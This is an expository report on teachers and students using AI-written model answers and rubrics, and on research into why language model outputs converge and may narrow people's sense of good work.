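# AI-generated exemplars and the standards of human work

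## How examples of good work set standards

An exemplar is a sample of work that shows what a given level of quality looks like, such as an old student essay with its grade attached, a specimen exam answer, or a cover letter that got someone a job. People have long learned standards partly from such samples. Language models can now write them in seconds for almost any task, and teachers, students, employers and job applicants ask for them and measure their own work against them. The evidence conflicts on whether this changes people's idea of good work and makes their work more alike.

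Emanuel School's *Can AI generated high-and low-quality exemplars improve pupils’ written answers?* is a British teacher's account of a lesson with a Year 9 physics class (ages 13 and 14) that had just learned about terminal velocity. The teacher asked ChatGPT for two explanations of how a skydiver reaches it, each at most 150 words, one worth full marks and one full of mistakes. Preparing them took about twenty minutes, including further prompting and the teacher's own corrections. The pupils analysed a paper copy of the full-mark answer in groups of three, did the same with the bad one, and then answered exam questions on their own. The teacher thought their answers were well structured, and the pupils scored well on a similar question in the end-of-topic test.

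The first prompt contained no mark scheme, though the teacher later thought that adding one would help. "Full marks" therefore initially meant whatever ChatGPT produced when asked for a full-mark answer, which a teacher who knew the subject then adjusted. This is a small worry for a 150-word answer on falling bodies, since physics teachers broadly agree on which forces it must name. A teacher who asks for a top-grade history essay leaves far more open, including how long the introduction should be, how early the writer should take a side, and how much doubt to admit.

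In this report, a model answer is an exemplar that someone presents as the best response, or as one worth full marks. An AI exemplar is an exemplar written wholly or mostly by a language model. A rubric is a list of criteria, with a description of each level, that markers use to score work. A standard is the level and kind of quality that people actually expect, whether or not anyone has written it down, so two departments can use the same rubric and hold different standards.

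### Why written criteria are not enough

Suppose a rubric asks for an essay that is "well argued". A student learns little from the phrase if they already know what a well-argued essay looks like in that subject, and even less if they don't. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, attributed this problem to fuzzy criteria. Unlike a sharp criterion such as correct spelling, which is either met or not, a fuzzy criterion such as originality is a matter of degree, and the word for it has no fixed meaning outside a context. A longer description doesn't solve the problem, because if the rubric explains "well argued" as "claims follow from relevant evidence", the student then has to work out what counts as relevant.

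Sadler lists more than fifty published criteria for marking writing, from punctuation to "flair". They overlap, so changing a piece's vocabulary usually changes its tone as well. A marker attends to a few at a time, and part of the skill is knowing which ones matter for the piece at hand. Much of this knowledge is tacit. Teachers often can't say in advance exactly what they are looking for, but they recognise it when a student hands it in.

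Carless and Chan (2017), in *Managing Dialogic Use of Exemplars*, argue that people acquire tacit knowledge by observing, imitating, taking part and talking, and that exemplars, as concrete pieces of work, can be easier to grasp than a list of criteria. Sadler thought neither descriptions nor examples were enough on their own and recommended using them together.

Whoever picks the examples sets a good part of the standard. According to Education Week (2011), the assessment specialist Grant Wiggins described exemplars as the "anchor" of an assessment and wanted them to reflect standards that hold in the wider world. Authentic Education likewise asks which samples should anchor the scoring and how high a standard they should set. Stronger samples make the same rubric harder to meet. When AI generates the samples, the model helps set that standard. Loughborough College, for example, offers its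 teachers a template prompt for producing a "student exemplar" essay. The teacher types in the criteria and chooses a level (superior, average or poor), and the model provides the first picture of what work at that level looks like.

Experienced markers also lack a fixed standard that would correct for a badly chosen sample. Sadler notes that teachers find it hard to judge a piece on its own. They first skim a batch to get a sense of what counts as barely satisfactory or excellent, and their expectations adapt to the range they find. If that is right, a change in what students typically submit can shift the standard without any change to the rubric.

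### Learning to judge, and learning by comparison

Teachers want exemplars to help students beyond a single assignment. *Developing evaluative judgement* (Tai, Ajjawi, Boud and colleagues, 2018) defines evaluative judgement as the capability to make decisions about the quality of one's own work and that of others, and proposes it as a goal of higher education. It requires both an internal sense of what quality is and the ability to apply that sense to an actual piece of work.

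Carless and Chan describe a class in which nine trainee science teachers read two excellent reflective essays, written for a task similar but not identical to theirs, and noted strengths and weaknesses before class. In the discussion, the teacher drew out their views and mostly held back his own. They argued over whether a table belongs in a reflective essay, which the criterion "presentation format" did not settle. The study can illustrate the method, but with nine students and no comparison class, it can't show that the method improves later work.

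AI output makes the ability to judge quality more necessary. Bearman and colleagues (2024), in *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence*, point out that generated text can look plausible and relevant while being generic, biased or out of date, and that the people likely to rely on it uncritically are those with a weak grasp of quality. A student who asks a chatbot for a sample essay because she doesn't know what a good one looks like is poorly equipped to tell whether she got one. In 2026 guidance quoted by Jones in *Preparing Learners to Think Beyond the Output*, Australia's higher education regulator wants students to be able to evaluate AI-generated content and to "recognise illusions of understanding".

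David Nicol, an education researcher at the University of Glasgow, argues that all feedback is internal. He defines it as the new knowledge people generate when they compare their current knowledge or work with an outside reference. In his view, a teacher's comment is only information until the student compares it with their essay and learns something from the comparison. Students can also generate feedback by comparing their work with an example, such as another student's essay, or with a textbook or diagram.

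Nicol and McCallum (2021), in *Making internal feedback explicit*, studied a first-year accounting course of 139 students and analysed the records of 41 of them. Each student wrote a 500-word essay and then reviewed three others in sequence. The first and third were by classmates. The second was a strong essay from the previous year, though the students did not know this. After each review they wrote comments on their own essay. These comments grew more elaborate with each comparison, and by the end they matched the teacher's comments and in some respects went beyond them. The comments students then received from their peers added little. The study measured the feedback students wrote for themselves, and did not show that they wrote better essays afterwards.

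In this account, students need to produce some work of their own before they see an exemplar, so that they have something to compare with it. After reviewing 40 empirical studies of exemplars, To, Panadero and Carless recommend that students write a draft before they see any. Carless adds in *Dialogic use of exemplars* that an exemplar shown at the outset may limit students' aspirations to the kind of approach it takes. eCampusOntario's *Inner Feedback…With ChatGPT's Help* describes how Nicol has since added ChatGPT to the method. Students do the task, generate a ChatGPT version, and compare both with a source the instructor has vetted. The ChatGPT version gives them one more thing to compare with, and nobody presents it as good work.

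That precaution makes sense under Nicol's own theory. Comparing two pieces of work shows how they differ, but doesn't by itself show which differences are faults. A student who compares her draft with a single full-mark answer may well think she should fix every difference.

### One model answer or several samples

Partly for this reason, many educators refuse to call a model answer an exemplar. The glossary entry in *Learning Exemplars*, from NSEAD, a British association for art and design teachers, begins "Exemplars are not model answers." It defines exemplars as carefully selected pieces by earlier students, or pieces a teacher builds from experience of how students respond. Carless and Chan likewise define exemplars as chosen samples of student work. The broader usage, in which a model answer is one kind of exemplar, is more convenient for discussing AI, but the narrower usage rests on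 a sound distinction. Real student samples show a level that students can reach, and a set of them shows that good work comes in different forms.

Sadler noted that many teachers feared exemplars would lead students to copy and so produce "convergent or stereotyped" work. He replied that a single exemplar can't convey a standard anyway. As the number of criteria grows, so does the number of ways to produce work of a given quality, so students need to see several pieces that look different but that markers judge equal. Otherwise they can't separate the quality from the particular essay that has it. He added that creative people usually know the conventions of a genre well before they break them, and that even slavish copying may teach something, after which the teacher can wean the student off it.

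It's a good reply, but it assumes several exemplars and a teacher who weans students off them. Classes often see only one exemplar. *Theorizing how teachers manage the use of exemplars* (Smyth and Carless, 2020) reports observations of twelve teachers of academic English at a Hong Kong university, seven of whom showed their class just one. Some of the seven said in interviews that a range would be better, and the main obstacle was time. Using a single model text is therefore an old habit that shouldn't be blamed on AI. A chatbot could even help, since it can produce a second and third sample in very little time. How much these help depends on how much they differ from the first.

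*University students’ perceptions towards using exemplars dialogically to develop evaluative judgement* (Chong, 2021) describes a range of four ways to use exemplars. In the first, teachers hand out "model essays", often without notes, for students to study by themselves. In the second, the teacher explains the verdict on the exemplar. The third is an open discussion led by the teacher, and the fourth is a discussion led by the students. A student who asks a chatbot for a top-grade essay and reads it alone at home is roughly in the first situation, but without a teacher.

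### Anchoring, fixation and convergence

Anchoring occurs when a value or example that people see first draws their later judgement or work towards it. A marker who sees a suggested mark of 80 before reading an essay will tend to give it a higher mark than one who sees a suggested 60.

Fixation means repeating features of an example when the task allows or asks for something different. A student may be showing fixation if a sample essay opens with a definition and closes with a rhetorical question, and their own essay on another topic does both. Reusing a feature the task requires, such as naming the forces on a skydiver in a physics answer, is not fixation.

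Convergence is a rise in similarity between the works of different people, so a single essay can't show it. Fixation on an example doesn't necessarily produce convergence. If thirty students each imitate a different essay, their work may stay as varied as before, but if they all imitate the same one, their essays will probably become more alike. So it matters whether AI exemplars resemble one another.

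The usual measure of convergence is pairwise similarity, the average similarity over all pairs of works in a group. Researchers typically turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and then score each pair of lists. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Writing s(i, j) for the score of essays i and j, the average for n essays is

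mean similarity = (sum of s(i, j) over all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2).

Three essays make three pairs. If the pairs have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8. If the pairs in another group of three score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.5, so the first group is more alike. The same calculation works for a class's thirty essays, which make 435 pairs.

Essays on the same question resemble each other regardless of what their writers have read, so an average similarity of 0.8 means little unless it is compared with the figure for a similar group, given the same task and measured with the same embedding method. The average doesn't measure quality or show whether the essays share opinions, structure or phrasing. It can also hide clusters of similar essays. For example, if four essays form two near-identical pairs, with a similarity of 0.95 within each pair and 0.3 between essays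 from different pairs, the average is about 0.52. That is close to the figure for the looser group of three above, even though every essay here has a near-duplicate.

### What makes a standard silent

An exam board that publishes a specimen answer sets a standard openly. Teachers know who issued it and can complain. A standard is silent when no organization adopted it, its source is unlabeled, and the people who use it assume it was already the norm.

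The skydiver answer did not meet this description, because the pupils knew that AI had written it. That knowledge seems to have been useful, because the teacher found them far more willing to criticise the answer than they would have been with a classmate's. But it is easy to lose track of who wrote an example. The Loughborough template is for generating essays written from the perspective of a student of a given level and ability. Once someone saves one as "sample essay, top band" and passes it to a colleague, the next class has no reason to doubt that a strong student wrote it.

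An unstated standard is also hard for the people who apply it to notice. Sadler, drawing on Wittgenstein, observes that markers comment on what is unusual and pass over what they expect. If AI exemplars made a certain essay structure normal, markers would stop seeing it as a choice and start to notice when an essay lacked it.

### Three kinds of evidence

To test an exemplar's effect most directly, researchers randomly assign some people to see an AI example and others to see a human-written example or none, then have everyone complete a task without AI. Since nobody has AI help during the task, any difference between the groups must come through people's own thinking. Comparing the AI group with people who saw no example shows the effect of having an example, while comparing it with people who saw a human-written example of similar quality comes closer to showing the effect of AI authorship.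 Such experiments are usually short, and an effect measured after twenty minutes may be gone in a month.

A second body of research observes people as they write with AI. It tells us about the texts that schools and firms now receive. But if those texts are more alike, the reason may be that the model wrote many of the sentences, and the writers' own standards may not have changed.

The third kind of data is population trends, which are changes over the years in the vocabulary or structure of, say, all the papers in a field. Only these trends can show that a change has reached a whole community. They are weak evidence of causes, since people may be pasting AI text, imitating it, or following a fashion that began before the models existed.

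The Emanuel lesson resembles the first kind, since the pupils saw an AI answer and later sat a test. But it had no comparison class, so nobody can tell how they would have scored after reading an answer by last year's best pupil, or after another twenty minutes of ordinary teaching.

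## How AI model answers and rubrics are made

The Emanuel teacher published the full prompt behind the skydiver answers, so readers can see which decisions the teacher made and which ChatGPT made. The teacher told the model to act as an expert physics teacher with decades of experience, named the course (Edexcel IGCSE Physics) and supplied the exam question. The teacher asked for two answers and an explanation of why one was great and the other wrong, and told the model to ask clarifying questions before writing.

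| What the teacher specified | What that left to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| The course and year group | How many marks the question carries, and which points earn them |
| The question about the skydiver | Where the explanation starts and stops, and how technical it gets |
| One answer worth full marks | The order of the points, the wording, and any extras a marker wouldn't need |
| One answer with several mistakes and misconceptions | Which mistakes, how many, and how obvious |
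| At most 150 words per answer | Prose or bullet points, and how much of the limit to use |
| An explanation of each verdict | The criteria behind the verdict |

The prompt included no mark scheme, so even the reasons for the verdicts came from ChatGPT. The teacher could take back only those decisions that the clarifying questions happened to cover.

According to Emanuel School, the teacher then checked the answers using knowledge of the subject and of the school's own course plan, and most of the further prompting went into making the answers longer. A check like this catches errors in the physics, but it is less likely to catch a choice that is only one of several good ones, such as the order in which the answer introduces the forces, because it doesn't look wrong. The teacher also offers colleagues a reusable version of the prompt, with blanks for the subject, year group, topic, question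 and word limit. It has no blank for the exam board, so a colleague who fills it in as it stands gives the model less information about the exam than the original prompt contained.

Other templates specify less. AI for Education's *Create Student Exemplars with an AI Chatbot* has blanks for the grade, subject, assignment, length and proficiency level, and a final one for anything else. Its sample prompt requests a "superior" essay of at least two pages on symbolism in *The Great Gatsby*, written from the perspective of an excellent tenth-grader, to illustrate an ideal essay structure. The prompt doesn't specify what that structure is, which symbols to discuss, or whether the essay should defend one reading of the novel. A teacher could add these details in the final blank, but the chatbot will produce a fluent essay without them.

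### Choosing from past work

In the older method, teachers chose exemplars from work marked in earlier years. According to *Why lecturers use exemplars and how they use them* (Hawe, Dixon and Hamilton, 2017), teachers choose samples that are typical of particular levels of quality. Markers had normally graded this work before anyone considered using it as an exemplar, so an "A" recorded a person's judgement. In the AI for Education template, "superior" is an instruction to the model, and the resulting essay has no grade until somebody marks it.

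A weak script from last year also contains a real student's mistakes, mixed in with things the student got right, whereas the mistakes in ChatGPT's weak answer were produced on request. ChatGPT's mistakes may resemble real ones on a topic as heavily taught as terminal velocity, and the Emanuel teacher found them very useful for discussing common misconceptions. A teacher has less reason to expect them to resemble students' mistakes on a newer or more unusual assignment.

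Past student work can also show several ways to earn a high mark, since different students wrote the top essays. In research that Hawe and colleagues review, students said exemplars had made them more aware of different ways to present a task. Three samples from one AI model may differ much less from each other.

Some teachers try to combine the two routes. AI for Education suggests pasting in anonymised past submissions so that the chatbot can write new samples in the students' style, or asking it to include particular grammatical mistakes. The new samples may then be more realistic in style, but they still have no grades. *A Practical Guide for Supporting Formative Assessment and Feedback Using Generative AI* (2025) recommends generating samples at several levels of quality, but notes a gap in the research on how well they work. It also cites evidence that ChatGPT writes better argumentative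 essays than students do. If so, a "superior" AI essay may set a level that no student in the class has reached.

Teachers did not always use student samples, though. Hawe and colleagues point out that university teachers have long used model answers, and that samples from earlier cohorts are comparatively new. Even lecturers who had such samples often showed only extracts. Hawe and colleagues surveyed 44 lecturers, interviewed 14 and observed three in one faculty at the University of Auckland, and concluded that lecturers used extracts partly to protect students' motivation.

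Collecting past work takes effort too. The University of Sussex requires lecturers to get the student's consent on a set form and keep a copy. The Emanuel teacher said that collecting pupils' work, or writing both answers by hand, would take too long, and that lessons in previous years had included no such exercise. The AI exemplar therefore didn't replace an earlier one in that classroom, and it would be a little unfair to compare it only with an ideal set of graded scripts.

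### Rubrics written by a model

Teachers find it hard to write a rubric's level descriptions, especially in the middle of the scale. *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (Riahi, Patukale and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops in summer 2025 in which 25 American middle- and high-school teachers tried MagicSchool, an AI tool for teachers. They first wrote a rubric by hand for a programming task, then generated one to compare. MagicSchool's rubric form has fields for the grade level, the scoring scale, the standards or objectives, a description of the assignment and, optionally, other preferences.

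One AI-generated rubric, for a ninth-grade assignment to write a program that draws a brick wall, has 24 descriptions, covering six criteria at four levels. Most of the lower-level descriptions are weakened copies of the top-level description for the same criterion. All six descriptions at the second-highest level, "Proficient", contain the word "mostly" or "minor", and the marker has to decide what counts as minor. The criteria also overlap. A pupil whose program has a fixed mortar thickness can lose marks for it under both "Handling Even/Odd Rows & Mortar" and "Parameterization & Flexibility".

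The teachers liked the rubrics fairly well. On a five-point scale, they gave average scores of 4.1 for how clearly the levels differed, 4.0 for fit with the assignment's goals, and 3.5 for whether the language suited the pupils' age. The lowest score in the survey, 2.75, was for how easily they could add, remove or revise criteria. The averages all appear to be multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that only 16 of the 25 teachers answered. In discussion, some complained of generic wording, and one commented that the tool had turned an optional feature into a main scoring criterion. The study did not test whether two teachers using the same rubric would give a program the same score.

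The low score for editing seems more important than the complaints about wording, because a teacher can fix a generic phrase in a minute if the tool allows it. But if changing the points means regenerating the whole rubric, as one group of teachers complained, a busy teacher may well keep the first version.

In *Using ChatGPT to create teaching materials*, Nordmann describes using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to rewrite the rubric for a first-year psychology essay written by 700 students and marked by a team of 10 or 11. Nordmann supplied the essay questions and asked for six criteria, two each on knowledge, analysis and communication. In a second prompt, Nordmann asked for descriptions at seven levels, from excellent to very poor.

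ChatGPT's criteria were close to Nordmann's, with additions. Where the original required a logical structure and paragraphs that formed a coherent narrative, ChatGPT specified an introduction, body and conclusion, with smooth transitions, none of which Nordmann's prompt had mentioned. These additions are easy to accept because they are ordinary advice, but an essay organised in some other way would now conflict with a written criterion.

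Nordmann found two faults in the rubric ChatGPT drafted. The top level for writing quality demanded flawless prose, so a single typo would keep the best essay in the year out of that level. Nordmann had once used a rubric with the same problem and recognised it. The draft also required current sources, although the essay was about the history of psychology. Another prompt improved the wording on errors, but the wording on sources still wasn't right after a further attempt, so Nordmann decided to edit it by hand. The final rubric was to combine parts of the old one with edited pieces of several ChatGPT versions, and the teaching team would review it before students saw it.

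Nordmann doubted that any of this would be useful without prior expertise. Two groups of workshop teachers thought that experienced teachers could refine a draft, while novices might copy and paste it. Another group thought that teachers with limited subject knowledge would benefit most. Both views could be right, in which case the teachers who most need the draft are also the least able to correct it.

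Research on AI model answers and rubrics still provides little evidence about their quality. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence as Evaluative Scaffolding*, 144 trainee primary teachers wrote a rubric and then revised it with the help of an exemplar and AI tools. Their attitudes to AI became much more positive, but the study measured those attitudes and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the rubrics improved.

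### Criteria that change as people read

The Emanuel teacher set a 150-word limit, then asked for longer answers after reading the first ones. Small reversals like this are common when people judge AI output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) call this pattern criteria drift. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria and automatic checks for a language model's output, and found that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria partly by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, which is a problem for any method that sets the criteria in advance.

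Later work has looked at how ratings change over longer periods. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) compared human ratings of AI-generated research ideas in two waves. It warns that when researchers tune a system to the first wave's ratings, an apparent improvement may vanish once they correct for the change in people's standards. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people for two weeks and collected a first and a later rating for 71 of their conversations with language models. Some people changed their rating after running the code or cooking the recipe, because they had learned how well the advice worked rather than because their standards had changed. Eight participants are too few to show how often this happens.

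Tool designers now treat drift as normal. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool that derives criteria from examples. The paper argues that many existing tools wrongly expect users to state their criteria in advance. It adds that scoring requires comparing works to find which features those at one level share and which features separate the levels.

This is consistent with Sadler's view that teachers recognise qualities they couldn't have listed beforehand. Revising a rubric after reading some work often improves it, but the result depends on whose work it is. If a teacher drafts a rubric, tries it on three AI-generated essays, and adjusts the wording until the scores look right, the rubric will be fitted to the model's essays instead of student essays. This example extends findings about chatbot evaluation to the classroom, where the effect may be weaker because teachers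 have already read many student essays.

### How common the practice is

Most surveys count exemplars together with other teaching materials, such as worksheets, so their figures don't show how many teachers use AI to make model answers. The National Education Union's *State of education*, a 2026 survey of 9,408 teachers in English state schools, found that 76% used AI for day-to-day work, up from 53% a year earlier, and 61% used it to create resources. Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* reports a 2026 YouGov poll of 1,033 UK teachers, in which 80% used AI for work and 76% of those users made resources such as plans and worksheets. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 33% of 2,232 US public school teachers used AI at least monthly to make worksheets or activities.

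The survey company Teacher Tapp has evidence that teachers in England use AI to make exemplars. Wespieser's *AI spy* lists uses that teachers described in November 2024, including model texts that show pupils "What A Good One Looks Like" and model answers for various exam boards, but it gives no percentages. A year later, Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reported that 54% of teachers who used AI did so for lesson planning and 50% for quizzes, but it gave no figure for exemplars.

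The National Literacy Trust, a British charity, comes closest to a direct count. In its 2024 survey, 35% of teachers who regularly used generative AI had generated model answers with it, according to TeachingTimes' *The role of generative AI in education*. In the next year's survey of 2,908 teachers, reported in *Young people and teachers’ use of generative AI to support literacy* (2025), 20.7% of those who used AI at least monthly had used it to model writing styles for pupils. The questions differ, so this doesn't show a decline. Both percentages leave out teachers who rarely or never use AI. Since 58.0% of the 2025 sample had used AI at all, the regular users who modelled writing styles with it made up at most about 12% of all the teachers surveyed. Making exemplars with AI is therefore an established practice among teachers, but probably a minority one. These figures also don't count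 students who ask a chatbot for a sample essay at home.

### What institutions tell staff

The Education Review Office's *Ready or not* describes most New Zealand schools' response to AI as unplanned, with teachers often deciding for themselves how and when to use it. *A New Era* (2025), from the Welsh inspectorate Estyn, calls for a coherent national approach. Universities have written more rules, but Loughborough University's *Universities Tell Students How to Use AI* (2025) observes that most of the discussion concerns students, even though staff may now be using AI to draft assignment briefs and rubric wording.

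The University of Sussex gives more specific guidance, telling lecturers that they may use student work, write exemplars themselves, or have a tool such as ChatGPT generate them. Like NSEAD, it distinguishes exemplars from model answers. It recommends samples from a range of grade bands, and wants lecturers to show how each sample maps onto the marking criteria. It also suggests posting exemplars on the course site, ideally from the start of term, and discussing them in class. A lecturer who followed all this would avoid the worst problems of giving students a single full-mark answer. The university requires a signed form before a lecturer can use a student's essay, but it doesn't ask lecturers, in its guidance on exemplars, to tell students when ChatGPT wrote one.

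## Why AI-written model answers resemble one another

Language models' sample essays vary less than one might expect, given that the models learn from the writing of millions of people. Researchers can partly explain why.

### How varied text leads to a favourite answer

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Given the start of a text, it learns to assign high probabilities to common continuations and low probabilities to rare ones. The software draws at random from this probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different essays. Researchers call a model at this stage a base model. Its output is varied, but it answers questions unreliably and may continue an essay question with more essay questions.

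Developers train a base language model further, first on examples of good answers and then, usually, on human preferences. In the standard method, people rate or compare answers to the same request, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model.

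Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the sameness to the people who give the ratings. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so of two equally good answers, raters will tend to prefer the more conventional one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model assigns to it. Apart from a noise term that later cancels, they write the reward as

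reward = true quality + α × log(base probability).

The number α is the strength of the bias, and would be zero if raters didn't care about familiarity. Let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has a known solution, which multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(reward/β). Substituting the reward turns the α term into an extra factor of (base probability)^(α/β), so that

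new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β),

where ∝ means that the values still need rescaling to add up to 1. Since β is positive, the exponent is above 1 whenever α is positive.

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same and cancels out. Suppose that three approaches to an essay would earn the same mark, and that the base model takes them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two students who ask separately get the same approach rises from 38% with the base model to 50%. With an exponent of 5, the most common approach would make up 92% of the answers.

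On this account, familiarity matters most where many answers are equally good, as in Sadler's tasks with many criteria. Rolling a die is an extreme case, because no answer is better than another. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to simulate 600 rolls, one request at a time, it gave a 4 or a 5 in 521 of them.

### How well the explanation holds up

The main evidence that α is positive comes from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and finds that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair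 had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

Of two equally correct answers, however, the more conventional one may also be clearer, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. The estimate also cannot be put directly into the formula, because it comes from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and an essay has hundreds of tokens. The data support an exponent above 1 but do not show how far above, so the 2 in the worked example is only an illustration.

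A more direct test uses Tulu 3, a family of models with a saved copy from each stage of training. *Verbalized Sampling* scores diversity as 100% minus the average similarity of a model's answers. Under ordinary prompting, the score fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after preference training. Part of that drop came before preference training, while the model was being trained on example answers, so the raters' taste can't be the whole cause.

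*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that the earlier stage, training on examples, can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the dataset. It also found that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match. Mode collapse, in which a model narrows onto a few answers, is therefore common but not inevitable.

The formula also describes only one model at a time. Sharpening makes two models agree more if they share a favourite answer, as in the example above, but can make them agree less if their favourites differ. If one model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the other's are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, squaring them lowers the chance of a match from 34% to 32%. Different companies' models may well share favourites, since much of their training text comes from the same public sources, but typicality bias alone doesn't guarantee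 that they will.

### Repetition within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether models give similar answers. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests, which have many reasonable answers, from real chatbot conversations. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow considerable randomness.

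When a model answered the same request more than once, the average similarity between pairs of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of model-request combinations. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared exact wording. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from a Chinese and an American company, both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, although two versions of one company's product are hardly independent.

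Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on text that other models wrote as possible reasons why different companies' models agree. They don't claim to know the cause, and companies keep the details of their training private.

They also found that the reward models' scores matched human ratings less well on answers that people had rated about equally than on the full set. They identified these answers using 25 human ratings per answer. A reward model may thus favour one of several answers that people like equally, and training would then push the language model towards it.

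The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Co-author Yulia Tsvetkov named education among the areas the findings affect, according to the Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school. However, the requests in the study were mostly short, and many were for creative writing or ideas. A school essay with a set text and a mark scheme gives the writer fewer choices, so some of the similarity among model answers would come from the teacher's requirements.

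### A stricter baseline

Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It also re-analysed 43 models' original answers, which Jiang and colleagues had shared.

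The two-cluster description fit neither set of answers. In the new set, 80.5% of the answers used the river and 13.6% the weaver, while sculptors and pickpockets were more common than weavers. Some answers offered several metaphors. In the original set, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it made answers look more alike than they usually are.

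The correction is only partly good news for someone who wants varied examples. The models do produce other metaphors, but a teacher who asks once will probably get the one about the river.

A more serious objection is that answers to the same request are bound to be somewhat alike, whoever wrote them, so the similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated requests is a poor baseline for judging an average of 0.8. One version of Jiang and colleagues' paper itself calls the unrelated answers only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

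Schaeffer and colleagues built a harder test from pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is still two to three times as high as the share among pairs with different ideas, but the gap is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

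Even this excess is hard to interpret without human answers to compare it with, because some writers in any group will have the same idea. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, for example. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing site, but stopped because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

They also challenged the original paper's emphasis on changing how developers train models. Rewording the request, for instance by telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, raised measured diversity across the 15 models, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

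### Comparison with human answers

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared model answers with human ones in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, from an existing collection of chat messages by volunteers. Then they generated 50 answers to each request from each of 23 models. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between those from different models, and 0.657 between those from different people.

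All three studies used the same embedding method, so their figures can be compared, but only roughly, because the requests and models differ.

| Two answers compared | Typical similarity | Study |
|---|---|---|
| To unrelated requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| To the same request, by different people | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| To the same request, by models, with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
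| To the same request, by different models | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| To the same request, by different models | 0.71–0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| To the same request, by the same model | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

The gap between 0.857 and 0.657 comes from comparing one model's repeated answers with answers from several people. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that many people consult the same model, and the argument fits a class whose pupils all use one chatbot. But comparing different models with different people is fairer, and it reduces the gap to 0.093. In that comparison, the models' answers were more alike than the human answers in 12 of the 13 languages, and the reverse was true in Basque.

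The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could raise their similarity. To check this for answers from the same model, Davey and colleagues cut every text to 500 characters, and the gap barely changed. The gap also remained when they used a measure that only counts shared strings of four characters. They did not run these checks on the comparison between different models, which is the fairer one. The human baseline is also small, at about three answers per request, and the study left out closed commercial models such as those behind ChatGPT.

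Models that translated better into a language tended to show a larger gap in that language. This is only a correlation, but it gives little reason to expect more capable models to write more varied essays by default.

### Recurring features of AI essays

Similarity scores don't show what the essays have in common, so researchers count grammatical and stylistic features in large collections of AI and human writing. They have to compare texts within the same register, the variety of language used in a particular situation, such as a lab report or a personal essay. A lack of first-person pronouns, for example, may be normal in a lab report but odd in a reflective essay. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that general claims about AI language miss such differences, and compares AI and human texts register by register on 67 features.

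The clearest grammatical difference is density. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) found that AI text was more informationally dense than both expert writing and reports that statistics students wrote before language models were available. Dense prose puts its content into nouns and noun phrases, and has fewer of the pronouns and everyday verbs common in speech. In an invented example, "The introduction of a phone ban produced an improvement in concentration" is denser than "When the school banned phones, I could concentrate."

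Density is partly a mark of experience, since the experts also wrote more densely than the students. A student who learns it from an AI exemplar may be learning something useful. But the AI text was even denser than the experts' writing, at least in this comparison, where the expert articles were less dense than traditional academic prose.

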